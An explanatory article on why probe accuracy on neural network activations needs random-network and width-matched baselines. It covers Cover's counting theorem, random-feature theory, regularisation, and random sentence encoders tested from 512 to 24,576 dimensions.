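# Random-network and width baselines for probe accuracy across model sizes

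## Probes, untrained networks and layer width

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains on a neural network's internal activations to test whether they predict a chosen property of the input. The property might be a word's part of speech, the contents of a square on a game board or the latitude of a city. The network's weights stay frozen while the researcher trains the probe. Probes are a standard tool of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and researchers have used them on image classifiers, translation systems, game-playing networks and large language models (LLMs).

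Probes often do well on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and wide random layers often give higher scores than narrow ones. Many papers treat a high probe score as a sign that training gave the network a representation of the property, but the input and the number of activations can produce a high score without training. The risk of wrongly attributing a score to training is greatest in comparisons between networks of very different sizes, such as a small network trained on one arithmetic task and an LLM with billions of weights.

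### Building a probe

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another, and the numbers in the new list are that layer's activations. To build a probe, a researcher first runs many inputs through the network and records the activations at a chosen layer. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, have a separate list for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the researcher must also pick a position or average over several. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) represents each input by the activations at its last token, because in the models studied only that position has access to the whole sequence.

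Human annotators or a program then label each recorded list with the true value of the property. For the board game Othello, a short program is enough, since the moves so far determine the state of every tile. The researcher fits the probe on part of the labelled data and tests it on the rest. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on Othello game transcripts, then fitted their probes on 80% of the examples and held out 20%.

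The simplest classifier for the job is linear. If h is the list of d activations, the probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W holds one weight for each pairing of an activation with a class, b holds one constant per class, and the softmax function turns the totals into probabilities that add up to 1. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave such classifiers the name "probes" and likened them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Fitting one is a convex problem, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network with one hidden layer, can pick up properties that no weighted sum recovers, but it also has more room to learn the task by itself.

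The representation's width, d, is the number of activations the probe reads at one layer and position. It is not the number of weights in the network, and the researcher can choose it to some extent. Early layers of the image classifier Inception v3 have a few million features, so Alain and Bengio fitted their probes there on a fixed random subset of them. On ResNet-50, another image classifier, they pooled each channel into a single number.

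For a property with separate categories, the usual score is accuracy, the share of held-out inputs that the probe labels correctly. For a numerical property such as latitude it is R², the share of the property's variance that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(zᵢ − ẑᵢ)² / Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²

Here zᵢ is the true value for input i, ẑᵢ is the probe's prediction and z̄ is the mean of the true values. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the mean, and it can be negative for a poor probe on held-out data. Held-out testing matters more as width grows, because extra columns never lower the R² of a least-squares regression on the data used to fit it, even if they contain pure noise. Testing on held-out data removes this automatic advantage, but a wide layer still has a real one because it gives the probe more combinations of the input to choose from.

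### Random layers on handwritten digits

Alain and Bengio's first worked example shows why a good held-out score can mislead. They used a small network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It had two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by two fully connected ones. They placed probes before and after each convolution, activation function and pooling step, and measured each probe's test error at the start and end of training. At the start, when all the weights were random, the test error still fell from about 8% to about 2% across the layers. The largest part of the drop came at the first ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero.

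None of that drop can come from new information about the digit. Each layer computes its activations only from the previous layer's, so it can keep or lose information but not add any. The random layers transformed the information in the pixels into a form that a weighted sum could use better. Someone who probed only the trained network and found 98% accuracy might well credit training, although untrained layers reach that accuracy too.

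MNIST is an easy task, and convolution suits images even when the filters are random, so the size of the effect may differ in other networks. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) finds a similar effect in nuclear-physics data. It compares two network designs, ResNet and PointNet, and reports that probes on randomly initialised encoders already beat a naive classifier substantially. Training improved results more for ResNet than for PointNet, whose random encoder was especially effective on one task. The random baseline therefore depends on the architecture as well as the data, so a baseline measured on one network can't be used for another.

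### Baselines for a probe score

*Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's (2021) review of the method, gives the hypothetical example of a probe that scores 87.8. Whether that is high or low depends on the comparison, and the common comparisons remove quite different things. A language model stores a list of numbers, called a token embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and looks these lists up before any other computation. Layers called transformer blocks then process them.

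| Comparison | How to obtain it | What subtracting it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance or majority class | Guess at random, or always give the commonest label | Success that needs no look at the input |
| Shuffled-label control | Permute the training labels among examples and refit the probe | Apparent success from flaws in the fitting and testing procedure |
| Control task | Give each input type, such as each word, a fixed random label | The probe's ability to memorise a label for each word |
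| Raw input or token embeddings | Fit the probe on the input before any layer has processed it | What pixels or single tokens already reveal |
| Block-randomised copy | Keep the trained token embeddings and draw random weights for the blocks | What the embeddings still supply after random processing at the same width |
| Untrained copy | Draw random weights for the entire network | What input, architecture and width supply with no training at all |

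Shuffled labels and control tasks both use random labels, but they give different baselines. Shuffling removes any relation between a training example's label and its content, so a sound procedure should score near chance on held-out data. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks, in which each word keeps the same random label in the training and test sets. A probe can then score well by identifying the word and applying the label learned in training, and nonlinear probes do this very well. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and propose it as a complement to random-network baselines. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and are harder to extend to whole sentences.

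An emotion-classification experiment in *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. A probe on layer 11 of a language model named the right emotion for 63.6% of held-out descriptions, almost 54 points above the chance rate of 10.0%. A shuffled-label control reached 10.6%, so the procedure was sound. But the same kind of probe on the token embeddings reached 54.5%, and a classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 54.6%, so the lead over either was only about 9 points. None of the baselines was an untrained copy of the model, so it is unclear how much of that 9-point lead random layers could have produced.

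Li and colleagues judge their Othello probes by the gap between the trained network and a randomised one. Probes on the randomised network already do better than a rule that calls every tile empty, which is wrong about 47% of the time. Li and colleagues do not find this surprising, since even a random network preserves some information about the moves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes the same position on language models, because a comparison with random guessing does not separate structure that the model computes from structure already present in the input. The gain over random is the trained network's score minus the score of the same probing procedure on an untrained or block-randomised copy.

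The choice of which random copy's accuracy to subtract matters because token embeddings are also trained. Subtracting the accuracy of a block-randomised copy isolates what the blocks learned, while subtracting that of an untrained copy also includes what the embeddings learned. The two results can differ greatly in a small network. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analysed a transformer that adds numbers and found that its trained embeddings already encode each number as sines and cosines at a few frequencies, which is the first step of the network's algorithm. A block-randomised copy would keep that step, so a probe for it would show little or no gain.

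### Small algorithmic networks and large language models

The adding network is an example of a small algorithmic network, a network of modest width trained from scratch on a single rule-governed task. Its task is addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113. There are only 12,769 possible pairs, and Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them. It has one layer of width 128, though a researcher could also probe the 512 hidden units inside that layer.

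Othello-GPT, the network of Li and colleagues, is larger, with eight layers of width 512 and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each tile on which a player can place a disc. After the network was trained on 20 million synthetic games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for the untrained network. Probe scores separate the two networks much less sharply than these error rates do, which is why the baseline needs to be measured.

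Among LLMs, the Pythia models (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) are convenient for this comparison. They range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and were all trained on the same English-language data in the same order. The developers saved each model at initialisation, before the first training step, so there is a true untrained copy at every size. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. With the original runs, that makes ten untrained copies per size, enough to see how much a random baseline varies with the random initial weights. The paper's experiments use probes on these untrained (step-0) models as the random reference.

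| Network | Layers | Width | Width relative to the adding network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular-addition transformer | 1 | 128 | 1× |
| Othello-GPT | 8 | 512 | 4× |
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 512 | 4× |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 | 6× |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 | 8× |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 16× |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16× |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 20× |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32× |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40× |

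A probe on the largest Pythia model takes forty times as many activations as input as a probe on the adding network. But width grows far more slowly than parameter count. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-12B, the number of parameters outside the embeddings rises about 600-fold, while the width rises only tenfold. Some of the models compared have the same width. Othello-GPT is as wide as Pythia-70M, and Cheng and colleagues studied five models from different developers, each with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters and a width of 4,096.

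Even the narrowest network in the table may be wide enough for random features to affect probe accuracy. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) reports a simulation in which the R² of a linear probe on an untrained network rose with width and came close to 1 at a width of about 100. The probe had to recover only two simple quantities, so a harder concept may well need a wider network.

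Suppose, then, that a probe on an LLM outscores a probe on a small algorithmic network. Write S for a trained network's score, B for its random baseline and G for its gain over random, so that S = B + G. The difference between the two networks splits into two parts:

S(LLM) − S(small) = [B(LLM) − B(small)] + [G(LLM) − G(small)]

When a probe scores higher on an LLM than on a small network, some of the difference may remain between untrained copies of the two. Width contributes to this remaining difference, as do depth and the input, since an LLM receives English text and the small network receives numbers or game moves. Suppose, with invented figures, that probes score 90% on the LLM and 80% on the small network, but 75% and 55% on their untrained copies. The untrained copies are then 20 points apart, twice as far as the trained networks, and training raises accuracy more in the small network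 (25 points) than in the LLM (15 points). How much of the difference would remain between real untrained networks is an empirical question.

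## Why a wider random layer is easier to read

A linear probe on a wider layer has more weights to adjust, so it can fit more labellings of its training examples, whatever the labels mean. Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem describes this effect. The probe can also approximate more functions of the input, which can improve its accuracy on new examples. The theory of random features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007, describes this second effect and is the better guide to held-out scores on untrained networks.

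### Fitting random labels

Suppose that a researcher records d activations for each of N inputs and labels every input by tossing a fair coin. A linear probe can fit these labels perfectly if some hyperplane, the flat surface on which the probe's weighted sum is zero, has all the heads on one side and all the tails on the other. Cover's theorem gives the probability that a hyperplane through the origin does this:

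P(N, d) = 2^(1−N) × Σ C(N−1, i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, d−1

Here C(N−1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N−1. The theorem requires the lists of activations to be in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. P(N, d) is also the chance of getting fewer than d heads in N−1 tosses of a fair coin.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. Let L(N, d) be the number of labellings of N points that a hyperplane can separate. Take one of these labellings and add a new point. If some separating hyperplane passes through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways. If none does, it extends in only one. The labellings that extend in two ways number L(N, d−1), because forcing the hyperplane through a given point removes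 one dimension. Therefore

L(N+1, d) = L(N, d) + L(N, d−1)

This is the rule that builds Pascal's triangle. Starting from the two possible labels of a single point, it gives L(N, d) = 2 × Σ C(N−1, i). Dividing L(N, d) by the 2^N possible labellings gives the probability.

Probes usually add a constant to the weighted sum, which has the same effect as one extra activation that always equals 1. For example, four points at the corners of a square have two coordinates each, so a probe with a constant has d = 3. It can separate 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The other two give the same label to diagonally opposite corners and different labels to adjacent ones, a pattern known as XOR.

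For 200 points, the probability climbs from almost nothing to near certainty as the width doubles from 64 to 128:

| Width d | Probability of a perfect fit to 200 random labels |
|---|---|
| 64 | 0.00000012 |
| 90 | about 0.08 |
| 100 | exactly 0.5 |
| 110 | about 0.92 |
| 128 | 0.99997 |

The halfway point always falls at N = 2d. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) therefore proposed 2d as the natural capacity of a linear classifier, or two random examples per adjustable weight. The switch becomes sharper as d grows, with the probability tending to 1 if N is a fixed percentage below 2d and to 0 if it is a fixed percentage above. By this measure, the adding network's layer of width 128 has a capacity of 256 random labels, and the largest Pythia model, with width 5,120, has a capacity of 10,240.

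Real activations may fall short of these figures because they are often not in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) show in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that this assumption usually fails when data lie close to low-dimensional structures, and that fewer labellings are then separable. If the activations span only r dimensions, the number of separable labellings cannot exceed the number for width r. A layer of width 5,120 whose activations spanned only 300 dimensions would have a capacity of at most 600 random labels.

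### A perfect fit and new inputs

Cover's theorem applies only to the training examples. If labels are assigned by coin toss, a probe's expected accuracy on new inputs is 50% at any width. For example, a probe on a layer of width 128 would almost always fit 200 shuffled labels perfectly but still score at chance on held-out data.

Cover also asked how many examples it takes to determine the label of a new point. He called a point ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both fit the training labels can put it on opposite sides. For random labels and large d, the probability that a new point is ambiguous tends to 1 when N is at most 2d, and to 1/(N/d − 1) when N is larger. It is still one half at three examples per dimension, and falls to one tenth at eleven.

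These figures are pessimistic for real concepts. Cover did not account for the fact that real categories tend to form clusters, or that training methods tend to place the hyperplane midway between the two groups. His count also treats all labellings alike, whereas someone who probes for a part of speech or a board square expects the label to depend on the input in some orderly way. Whether a random layer helps with new inputs therefore depends on the concept as well as the width.

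### From random features to readable concepts

A random feature is a fixed, nonlinear function of the input with randomly drawn parameters. One unit in an untrained layer is an example. Another is the cosine

ψ(x) = √2 cos(w·x + b)

where x is the input, the entries of w come from a normal distribution and b is a random angle between 0 and 2π.

In 2007, Rahimi and Recht used such features to speed up kernel machines in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*. A kernel κ(x, x′) is a number that measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel machine predicts a value for a new input from its similarity to the training examples, which is slow when the training set is large. Rahimi and Recht instead computed random features whose products average to the kernel, then fitted a linear model to them. For example, with standard normal weights, the average of ψ(x)ψ(x′) over many random cosines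 is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), which is close to 1 for similar inputs and close to 0 for distant ones.

A linear probe on an untrained layer has the same design, with the layer's units as the random features. Kutluozen and colleagues use the theory to prove a guarantee for probes. If each concept belongs to the kernel's function space, a linear probe with squared error of at most ε exists with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

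d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d | Width, here the number of random features |
| k | Number of numerical concepts that the probe predicts at once |
| K | Upper limit on the absolute value of any single feature |
| R | Upper limit on the norm of each concept in the kernel's function space (unrelated to the R² score) |
| ε | Permitted squared error, averaged over inputs and added up over the k concepts |
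| δ | Permitted probability that the random draw produces an unsuitable set of features |

The kernel's function space contains every function that is a weighted average over the infinitely many possible features. A function's norm is the smallest root-mean-square weight that produces it. Under common kernels such as the one above, the norm tends to be small for functions that change gently with the input and large for those that flip back and forth.

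The proof works much like the theory of opinion polls. Take a single concept z. Because z is in the function space, it equals the average of β(ω)ψ_ω(x) over all possible features, where ω stands for a feature's random parameters and β(ω) is its weight. The mean square of these weights is at most R². Now draw only d features and average over those:

ẑ(x) = (1/d) × Σ β(ωᵢ) ψ_ωᵢ(x)

The estimate ẑ is a weighted sum of the features, so a linear probe can compute it. Its average over random draws equals z(x). Each term has a mean square of at most K²R², so the mean squared error of ẑ is at most K²R²/d. For k concepts, the mean squared errors add up to at most kK²R²/d.

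That is an average over draws, but a researcher has only one random network. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a nonnegative quantity exceeds ε is at most its mean divided by ε. The probability of a bad draw is therefore at most kK²R²/(dε), which is no more than δ when d is at least kK²R²/(δε).

For one concept with K²R² = 10, and with ε and δ both equal to 0.1, the bound is 10/0.01 = 1,000 features. Halving ε doubles it to 2,000. The upper limit on the average error is inversely proportional to width, so the error is at most 0.078 at width 128 and at most 0.002 at width 5,120. If the concept has a variance of 1, the best probe's R² would average at least 0.92 on the narrow random layer and 0.998 on the wide one. The value of 10 is only an illustration, but the example shows how width alone can produce a difference in score between two untrained networks.

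The bound gives a sufficient number of random features, but far fewer are often enough. Kutluozen and colleagues note that stronger assumptions give smaller bounds, and about 100 random features were enough in their simulation. In a deep network, the units of one layer also depend on the same random weights in the layers below. The argument then applies with those lower layers held fixed, and they determine the kernel.

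The theorem also guarantees only that good probe weights exist. The researcher still has to find them from a limited set of labelled examples. A year later, *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (Rahimi and Recht, 2008) bounded the test error of such models in terms of both the number of random features and the size of the dataset, so adding features without adding data may not help.

### The need for nonlinearity

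If the random layer is purely linear, extra width adds nothing once the layer is at least as wide as its input. Let A be the layer's matrix of random weights. A probe with weights v on this layer computes

v·(Ax) = (Aᵀv)·x

which is just another weighted sum of the original input. Any concept that the probe can read from the layer, it could have read from the input directly. Cover's count leads to the same conclusion, since the points still span no more dimensions than the input did.

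In *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features*, Amid, Anil and colleagues (2022) tested this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small colour photographs. They computed each of 3,072 features as the single output of a separate, randomly initialised network. They chose 3,072 because each photograph has that many pixel values, so any improvement over raw pixels had to come from better features rather than more of them. They then trained a linear classifier on the features.

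Every nonlinear network, from a two-layer design to a 200-layer ResNet, beat the classifier on raw pixels. A random linear projection did about as well as the pixels. As Amid and colleagues increased the number of features, accuracy rose steadily for all the nonlinear networks but not for the linear projection. Random sentence encoders with 512 to 24,576 dimensions offer a similar test on text.

In a separate test, Amid and colleagues kept the number of features at 3,072 and widened the hidden layers of the random networks that produced them. Accuracy improved only slightly. So the number of features the probe reads may matter more than the width of the hidden layers, although this test used only simple fully connected networks.

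The quality of the random features also depended on the network's activation function and initialisation. Sigmoid activations gave worse features in all three designs that Amid and colleagues compared, and ResNet-18's features were much worse under some standard initialisation rules than under its usual one. An untrained copy is therefore a fair baseline only if it uses the same initialisation rule as the trained network.

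### Width and the intrinsic dimension of the data

Data with many coordinates may vary in only a few independent ways, and the number of these ways is its intrinsic dimension. The estimated intrinsic dimension of the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is about 40 or less, even though each image contains hundreds or thousands of pixel values.

Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*, prove that the width a random layer needs can depend on this smaller number. Their data lie on two flat subspaces that meet only at the origin, one for each class, and each with r dimensions. The layer multiplies the input by normally distributed random weights and squares the results. With probability at least 1 − δ, a hyperplane separates the two classes completely once the width is of order

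r³ / sin²θ × log(r/δ)

where θ is the smallest angle between the subspaces. The number of pixels or other input coordinates does not appear. Doubling r multiplies the required width by a little more than eight, and classes at a narrow angle to each other also need more width. Earlier theorems for data of any shape required a width that grows exponentially with dimension in the worst case.

The XOR pattern is a small example. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to one class, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to the other. A linear layer cannot separate the classes, and squaring the coordinates without mixing them first turns all four points into (1, 1). But a unit that computes (x₁ + 2x₂)² gives 9 for both points in the first class and 1 for both points in the second, so a probe can separate them with a threshold. Almost any random weights would work in place of 1 and 2.

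To prove the general result, Xu and colleagues build a probe that adds a unit's activation if the unit's random weights have a larger component in the first class's subspace, and subtracts it otherwise. Inputs from the first class tend to produce larger squares on the units it adds, which pushes the total above zero, and inputs from the second class push it below. With enough units, this holds for every point in both subspaces at once, including points never sampled.

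The experiments on artificial data support the theorem. As the random layer grew wider, linear classifiers reached perfect accuracy on both training and test examples. This also happened with ReLU and other activation functions. ReLU needed noticeably more width than squaring, but the width it needed grew similarly with the intrinsic dimension.

The evidence from real images is weaker. Xu and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. On both, the classifiers reached near-perfect training accuracy at a width of 2,048 to 4,096, although CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many pixel values. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the raw input dimension hardly matters. But both experiments used the same number of training images, and by Cover's count, 4,096 features are enough to fit random labels on about 8,192 images.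 The similar widths may therefore partly reflect the number of training images.

If the theorem is a good guide to real data, no single width is large enough for every probe. A layer of width 512 could be wide enough for one set of inputs and too narrow for another.

### Concepts that random features miss

Some concepts can't be read from a random layer of any realistic width because their norm is too large. Parity is the standard example. Each input is a list of 20 values, each +1 or −1, and the label is whether the number of −1s among ten chosen values is even or odd. Changing any one of the ten flips the label, so almost identical inputs often have opposite labels.

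A random layer can do little here. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten inputs from 20, and each gives a different parity. Over all possible inputs, these parities are uncorrelated. A layer of width d spans at most d dimensions, so its R² scores on all 184,756 parities add up to at most d. If the layer's weights all come from the same distribution, no choice of ten inputs has an advantage. The expected R² for any one parity is therefore at most d/184,756, which is 0.07% at width 128 and 2.8% at width 5,120.

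In Kutluozen and colleagues' bound, K²R² is at least 184,756 for such a parity, so with ε and δ at 0.1 the guarantee requires more than 18 million features. Parity over two of the 20 inputs is far easier, with only 190 possible pairs.

A network trained to compute the ten-input parity could represent it exactly, so a probe could reach an R² of 1. A high score would be strong evidence of learning, because width alone could not have produced it. The same score would be much weaker evidence if the target were a smooth function of a few inputs.

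### Too few examples for the width

Greater width can also lower a probe's score on new inputs, because a least-squares probe fits chance patterns in the training data too. For normally distributed activations, let σ² be the error that would remain even with the best possible weights. Having to estimate those weights from N examples adds, on average,

σ² × d / (N − d − 1)

to the error on new inputs, provided that d is smaller than N − 1. With 1,000 examples, the extra error is about 15% of σ² at width 128, about 105% at width 512 and more than 900% at width 900. Going from 128 to 512 activations would therefore improve the test score only if the extra features reduced σ² by at least 44%.

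Once d exceeds N, many sets of weights usually fit the training data exactly. Test error can then fall again as width increases, particularly if the fitting method picks the set with the smallest weights. A random baseline's accuracy can therefore dip at intermediate widths, and this dip reflects the number of labelled examples and has little to do with the concept.

Regularisation reduces the problem. Ridge regression, the usual choice for numerical concepts, adds a penalty λ × Σwᵢ² to the training error, where the wᵢ are the probe's weights. A larger λ keeps the weights smaller. The right λ depends on the width, the number of examples and the scale of the activations. An activation that varies little needs a large weight to affect the prediction, so the same λ shrinks its contribution more.

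A fixed penalty can distort a comparison between trained and random networks. Kutluozen and colleagues probed an untrained vision transformer and obtained an average R² of 0.33 with a fixed penalty. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, which tests several values on held-out parts of the training data, the score rose to 0.66. The fixed penalty had restricted the random features more than the trained ones because the random features had lower variance, and therefore exaggerated the benefit of training. A fair comparison requires tuning the penalty separately for each network and layer.

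### Information loss in deep random networks

The arguments for width assume that the random layer still receives the relevant information, but earlier random layers in a deep network may have lost some of it. On a typical input, about half the units in a random ReLU layer output zero. If the input varies in n independent directions and the layer has n units, only about n/2 activations are nonzero, which is too few to determine the input.

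Even a layer somewhat wider than its input can map different inputs to the same output. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) uses Cover's theorem to study this for large layers with normally distributed weights. If the layer has clearly fewer than 3n units, setting aside n − 1 of them leaves fewer than 2n. Cover's theorem applies to the remaining units' weight vectors as it did to the data points, so some input almost certainly makes all of these units zero. At most n − 1 activations then remain, so different inputs near that one can produce the same output. Such inputs may be rare, and data of low intrinsic dimension can remain distinguishable with fewer active units. This may be why the untrained layers of the digit classifier improved the probe's accuracy instead of reducing it.

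Amid and colleagues found that extra depth did not improve the random features of fully connected networks. They also removed the skip connections from ResNet-18, which add a layer's input to its output and so let information bypass the random transformation. Removing them lowered the accuracy of the random features, but the trained network performed about as well as before.

Transformers have skip connections around their attention and feed-forward layers, so an untrained transformer should preserve more of its input than a plain stack of random layers. But LLMs are usually both wider and deeper than small algorithmic networks. The extra width tends to raise the random baseline, though the extra depth may partly offset this.

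## Random sentence encoders from 512 to 24,576 dimensions

A sentence encoder turns a sentence of any length into one fixed-length list of numbers, called a sentence embedding. In the late 2010s, many encoders used pretrained word embeddings, lists of about 300 numbers per word that another model had learned from large amounts of text. Researchers compared encoders by training a simple classifier on each one's frozen embeddings, which amounts to probing. The embeddings ranged from a few hundred to several thousand dimensions, so width could affect the ranking, and researchers could use random encoders to measure its effect.

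### Untrained encoders on ten linguistic properties

*What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced ten probing tasks built from sentences in books, each with 100,000 training and 10,000 test sentences. Two concern the surface of the sentence: its length, and which of 1,000 words it contains (word content). Three concern syntax: the depth of the parse tree, the sequence of top-level phrases, and whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. The other five concern meaning: the tense of the main verb, whether the subject is singular or plural, whether the object is singular or plural, whether a noun or verb has been replaced with a random one (odd word out), and whether two clauses have been swapped.

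Most of Conneau and colleagues' encoders were LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time and update an internal state after each word. A bidirectional LSTM reads the sentence in both directions. To get one embedding per sentence, they either kept the last state or took each unit's highest value over all positions (max pooling). They trained some copies on tasks such as translation and left others with random weights. All used the same pretrained word embeddings, so the untrained encoders resemble block-randomised copies more than fully untrained networks.

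| Task (accuracy, %) | Majority class | Averaged word embeddings | Untrained LSTM, max pooling | Same LSTM trained to translate into French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 |
| Word content | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Top-level phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Swapped words | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| Odd word out | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Swapped clauses | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 |

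Over all ten tasks, the untrained LSTM averaged 74.9% and the trained one 76.3%. The averages are close because training lowered the word content score by 30 points but raised the other nine by about 5 points on average. An LSTM trained to reproduce its own input did even worse on word content, at 17.5%, although that task requires information about the words. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the LSTM may store this information in a form that their probe cannot easily read, so scoring below the untrained network does not necessarily mean that training destroyed the information.

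They concluded that the architecture of the LSTM with max pooling must build in useful assumptions about sentences. Random recurrent weights roughly encode word position, which could explain the network's success with swapped words. But position should not help with the odd word out, since the replacement can occur anywhere, so they suspected that other architectural biases also helped.

Width is a competing explanation, because the averaged embeddings had only 300 dimensions, while the LSTM had layers of 512 units. The good result also depended on the pooling. An untrained LSTM that kept only its last state averaged 59.5% over the ten tasks, and an untrained convolutional encoder averaged about 59%. Both scored well below the averaged word embeddings, which reached 67.4%.

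### Three ways to encode a sentence at random

*No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) compared trained and random encoders at the same width. Its three random encoders all start from pretrained word embeddings and have fixed random weights.

The simplest is a random projection, which the paper calls a bag of random embedding projections. It multiplies each word's embedding e by a random matrix W with one row per output dimension, then pools over the words. With max pooling, the sentence embedding is

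h = max(We₁, We₂, …, Weₙ)

where the maximum applies to each dimension separately. Pooling matters here because the projection itself is linear, so averaging over words would give a linear probe nothing new. Taking the maximum is a nonlinear step, so each row of W contributes a new random feature.

The second encoder is a bidirectional LSTM with random weights. The third is an echo state network, a simpler recurrent design that updates its state h after each word as follows:

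sᵢ = f(Weᵢ + Uhᵢ₋₁ + b)

hᵢ = (1 − α)hᵢ₋₁ + αsᵢ

W, U and b are random, f is an activation function, and α sets how far the new state replaces the old one. Keeping the largest absolute eigenvalue of U below 1 usually makes the influence of earlier words fade. This network also processes each sentence in both directions and uses max pooling.

Wieting and Kiela then fitted a logistic regression, the linear softmax probe described earlier, for each of ten downstream tasks. These tasks resemble practical applications, unlike probing tasks, which each isolate one linguistic property. Six involve classifying single sentences, for example by the sentiment of a film review or the type of answer a question calls for. Four involve comparing two sentences, for example to detect paraphrases. Eight scores are accuracies and two are correlations with human ratings, which the paper multiplies by 100. The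 scores for random encoders are averages over five random seeds.

The main trained encoders used for comparison were InferSent and SkipThought. InferSent is a bidirectional LSTM with max pooling, trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. SkipThought was trained on neighbouring sentences in books. The paper that introduced InferSent, *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (2017), had already tested an untrained version of the encoder. That version scored 77.5% on film reviews, compared with 81.1% after training on the full data.

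### Trained and random encoders at 4,096 dimensions

At 4,096 dimensions, InferSent beat the best random encoder for each task by an average of 1.7 points. SkipThought, with 4,800 dimensions, scored 0.4 points below the best random encoder. The SkipThought comparison is not quite fair because SkipThought used older word embeddings. Wieting and Kiela suspect it would do much better with newer ones.

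The benefit of training varied by task. InferSent led by 3.4 points on product reviews and 2.9 on one test of sentence similarity, but had no lead in telling subjective from objective sentences. Among the random encoders, the echo state network scored highest on eight of the ten tasks. Wieting and Kiela attribute this mainly to its larger number of settings, which they tuned on validation data.

Their equal-dimension rule follows from the comparison with averaged word embeddings, until then a common baseline. Under the rule, an encoder with n dimensions must be compared with a random projection of n dimensions, not with a narrower average of word embeddings. InferSent's average score was 84.5, against 79.9 for the 300-dimensional average, a lead of 4.7 points before rounding. Its lead over a random projection of equal width was only 2.7 points, so someone using the narrower baseline would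 credit training with 2 points that random features can supply.

The rule also allows a randomly initialised version of the encoder as the baseline, alongside the random projection or instead of it. Equal width alone does not make a comparison fair, and Wieting and Kiela recommend keeping the word embeddings, the classifier and its settings the same across systems.

### Scores as width increases

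To see how far the effect of width extends, Wieting and Kiela tested all three random encoders at 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192, 12,288 and 24,576 dimensions. They ran this sweep on the ten downstream tasks but not on the linguistic probing tasks. Scores mostly rose with width, and on three tasks, including question type, they still seemed to be rising at the largest width. The classifier probably began to overfit on sentence similarity and, with the random projection, on an entailment task.

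| Encoder | Average at original width | Average at 24,576 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word embeddings | 79.9 (300 dimensions) | not tested |
| Random projection | 81.8 (4,096) | 82.5 |
| Random LSTM | 81.8 (4,096) | 82.9 |
| Echo state network | 82.7 (4,096) | 83.9 |
| SkipThought | 82.4 (4,800) | 80.7, after projection |
| InferSent | 84.5 (4,096) | 83.4, after projection |

A sixfold increase in width added only 0.6 to 1.2 points on average, although scores on individual tasks changed more. The echo state network's score rose from 87.9% to 92.2% on question type but fell from 74.4 to 73.1 on sentence similarity.

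At the largest width, the probe had more weights per class than many tasks had examples. The film-review task has about 11,000 sentences and the question task about 6,000. By Cover's count, 24,576 dimensions are enough to fit random labels on about 49,000 examples, so a perfect fit to the training data would not have been evidence that the features were useful. Held-out scores still rose, which suggests that the additional features were useful and that regularisation limited overfitting on most tasks.

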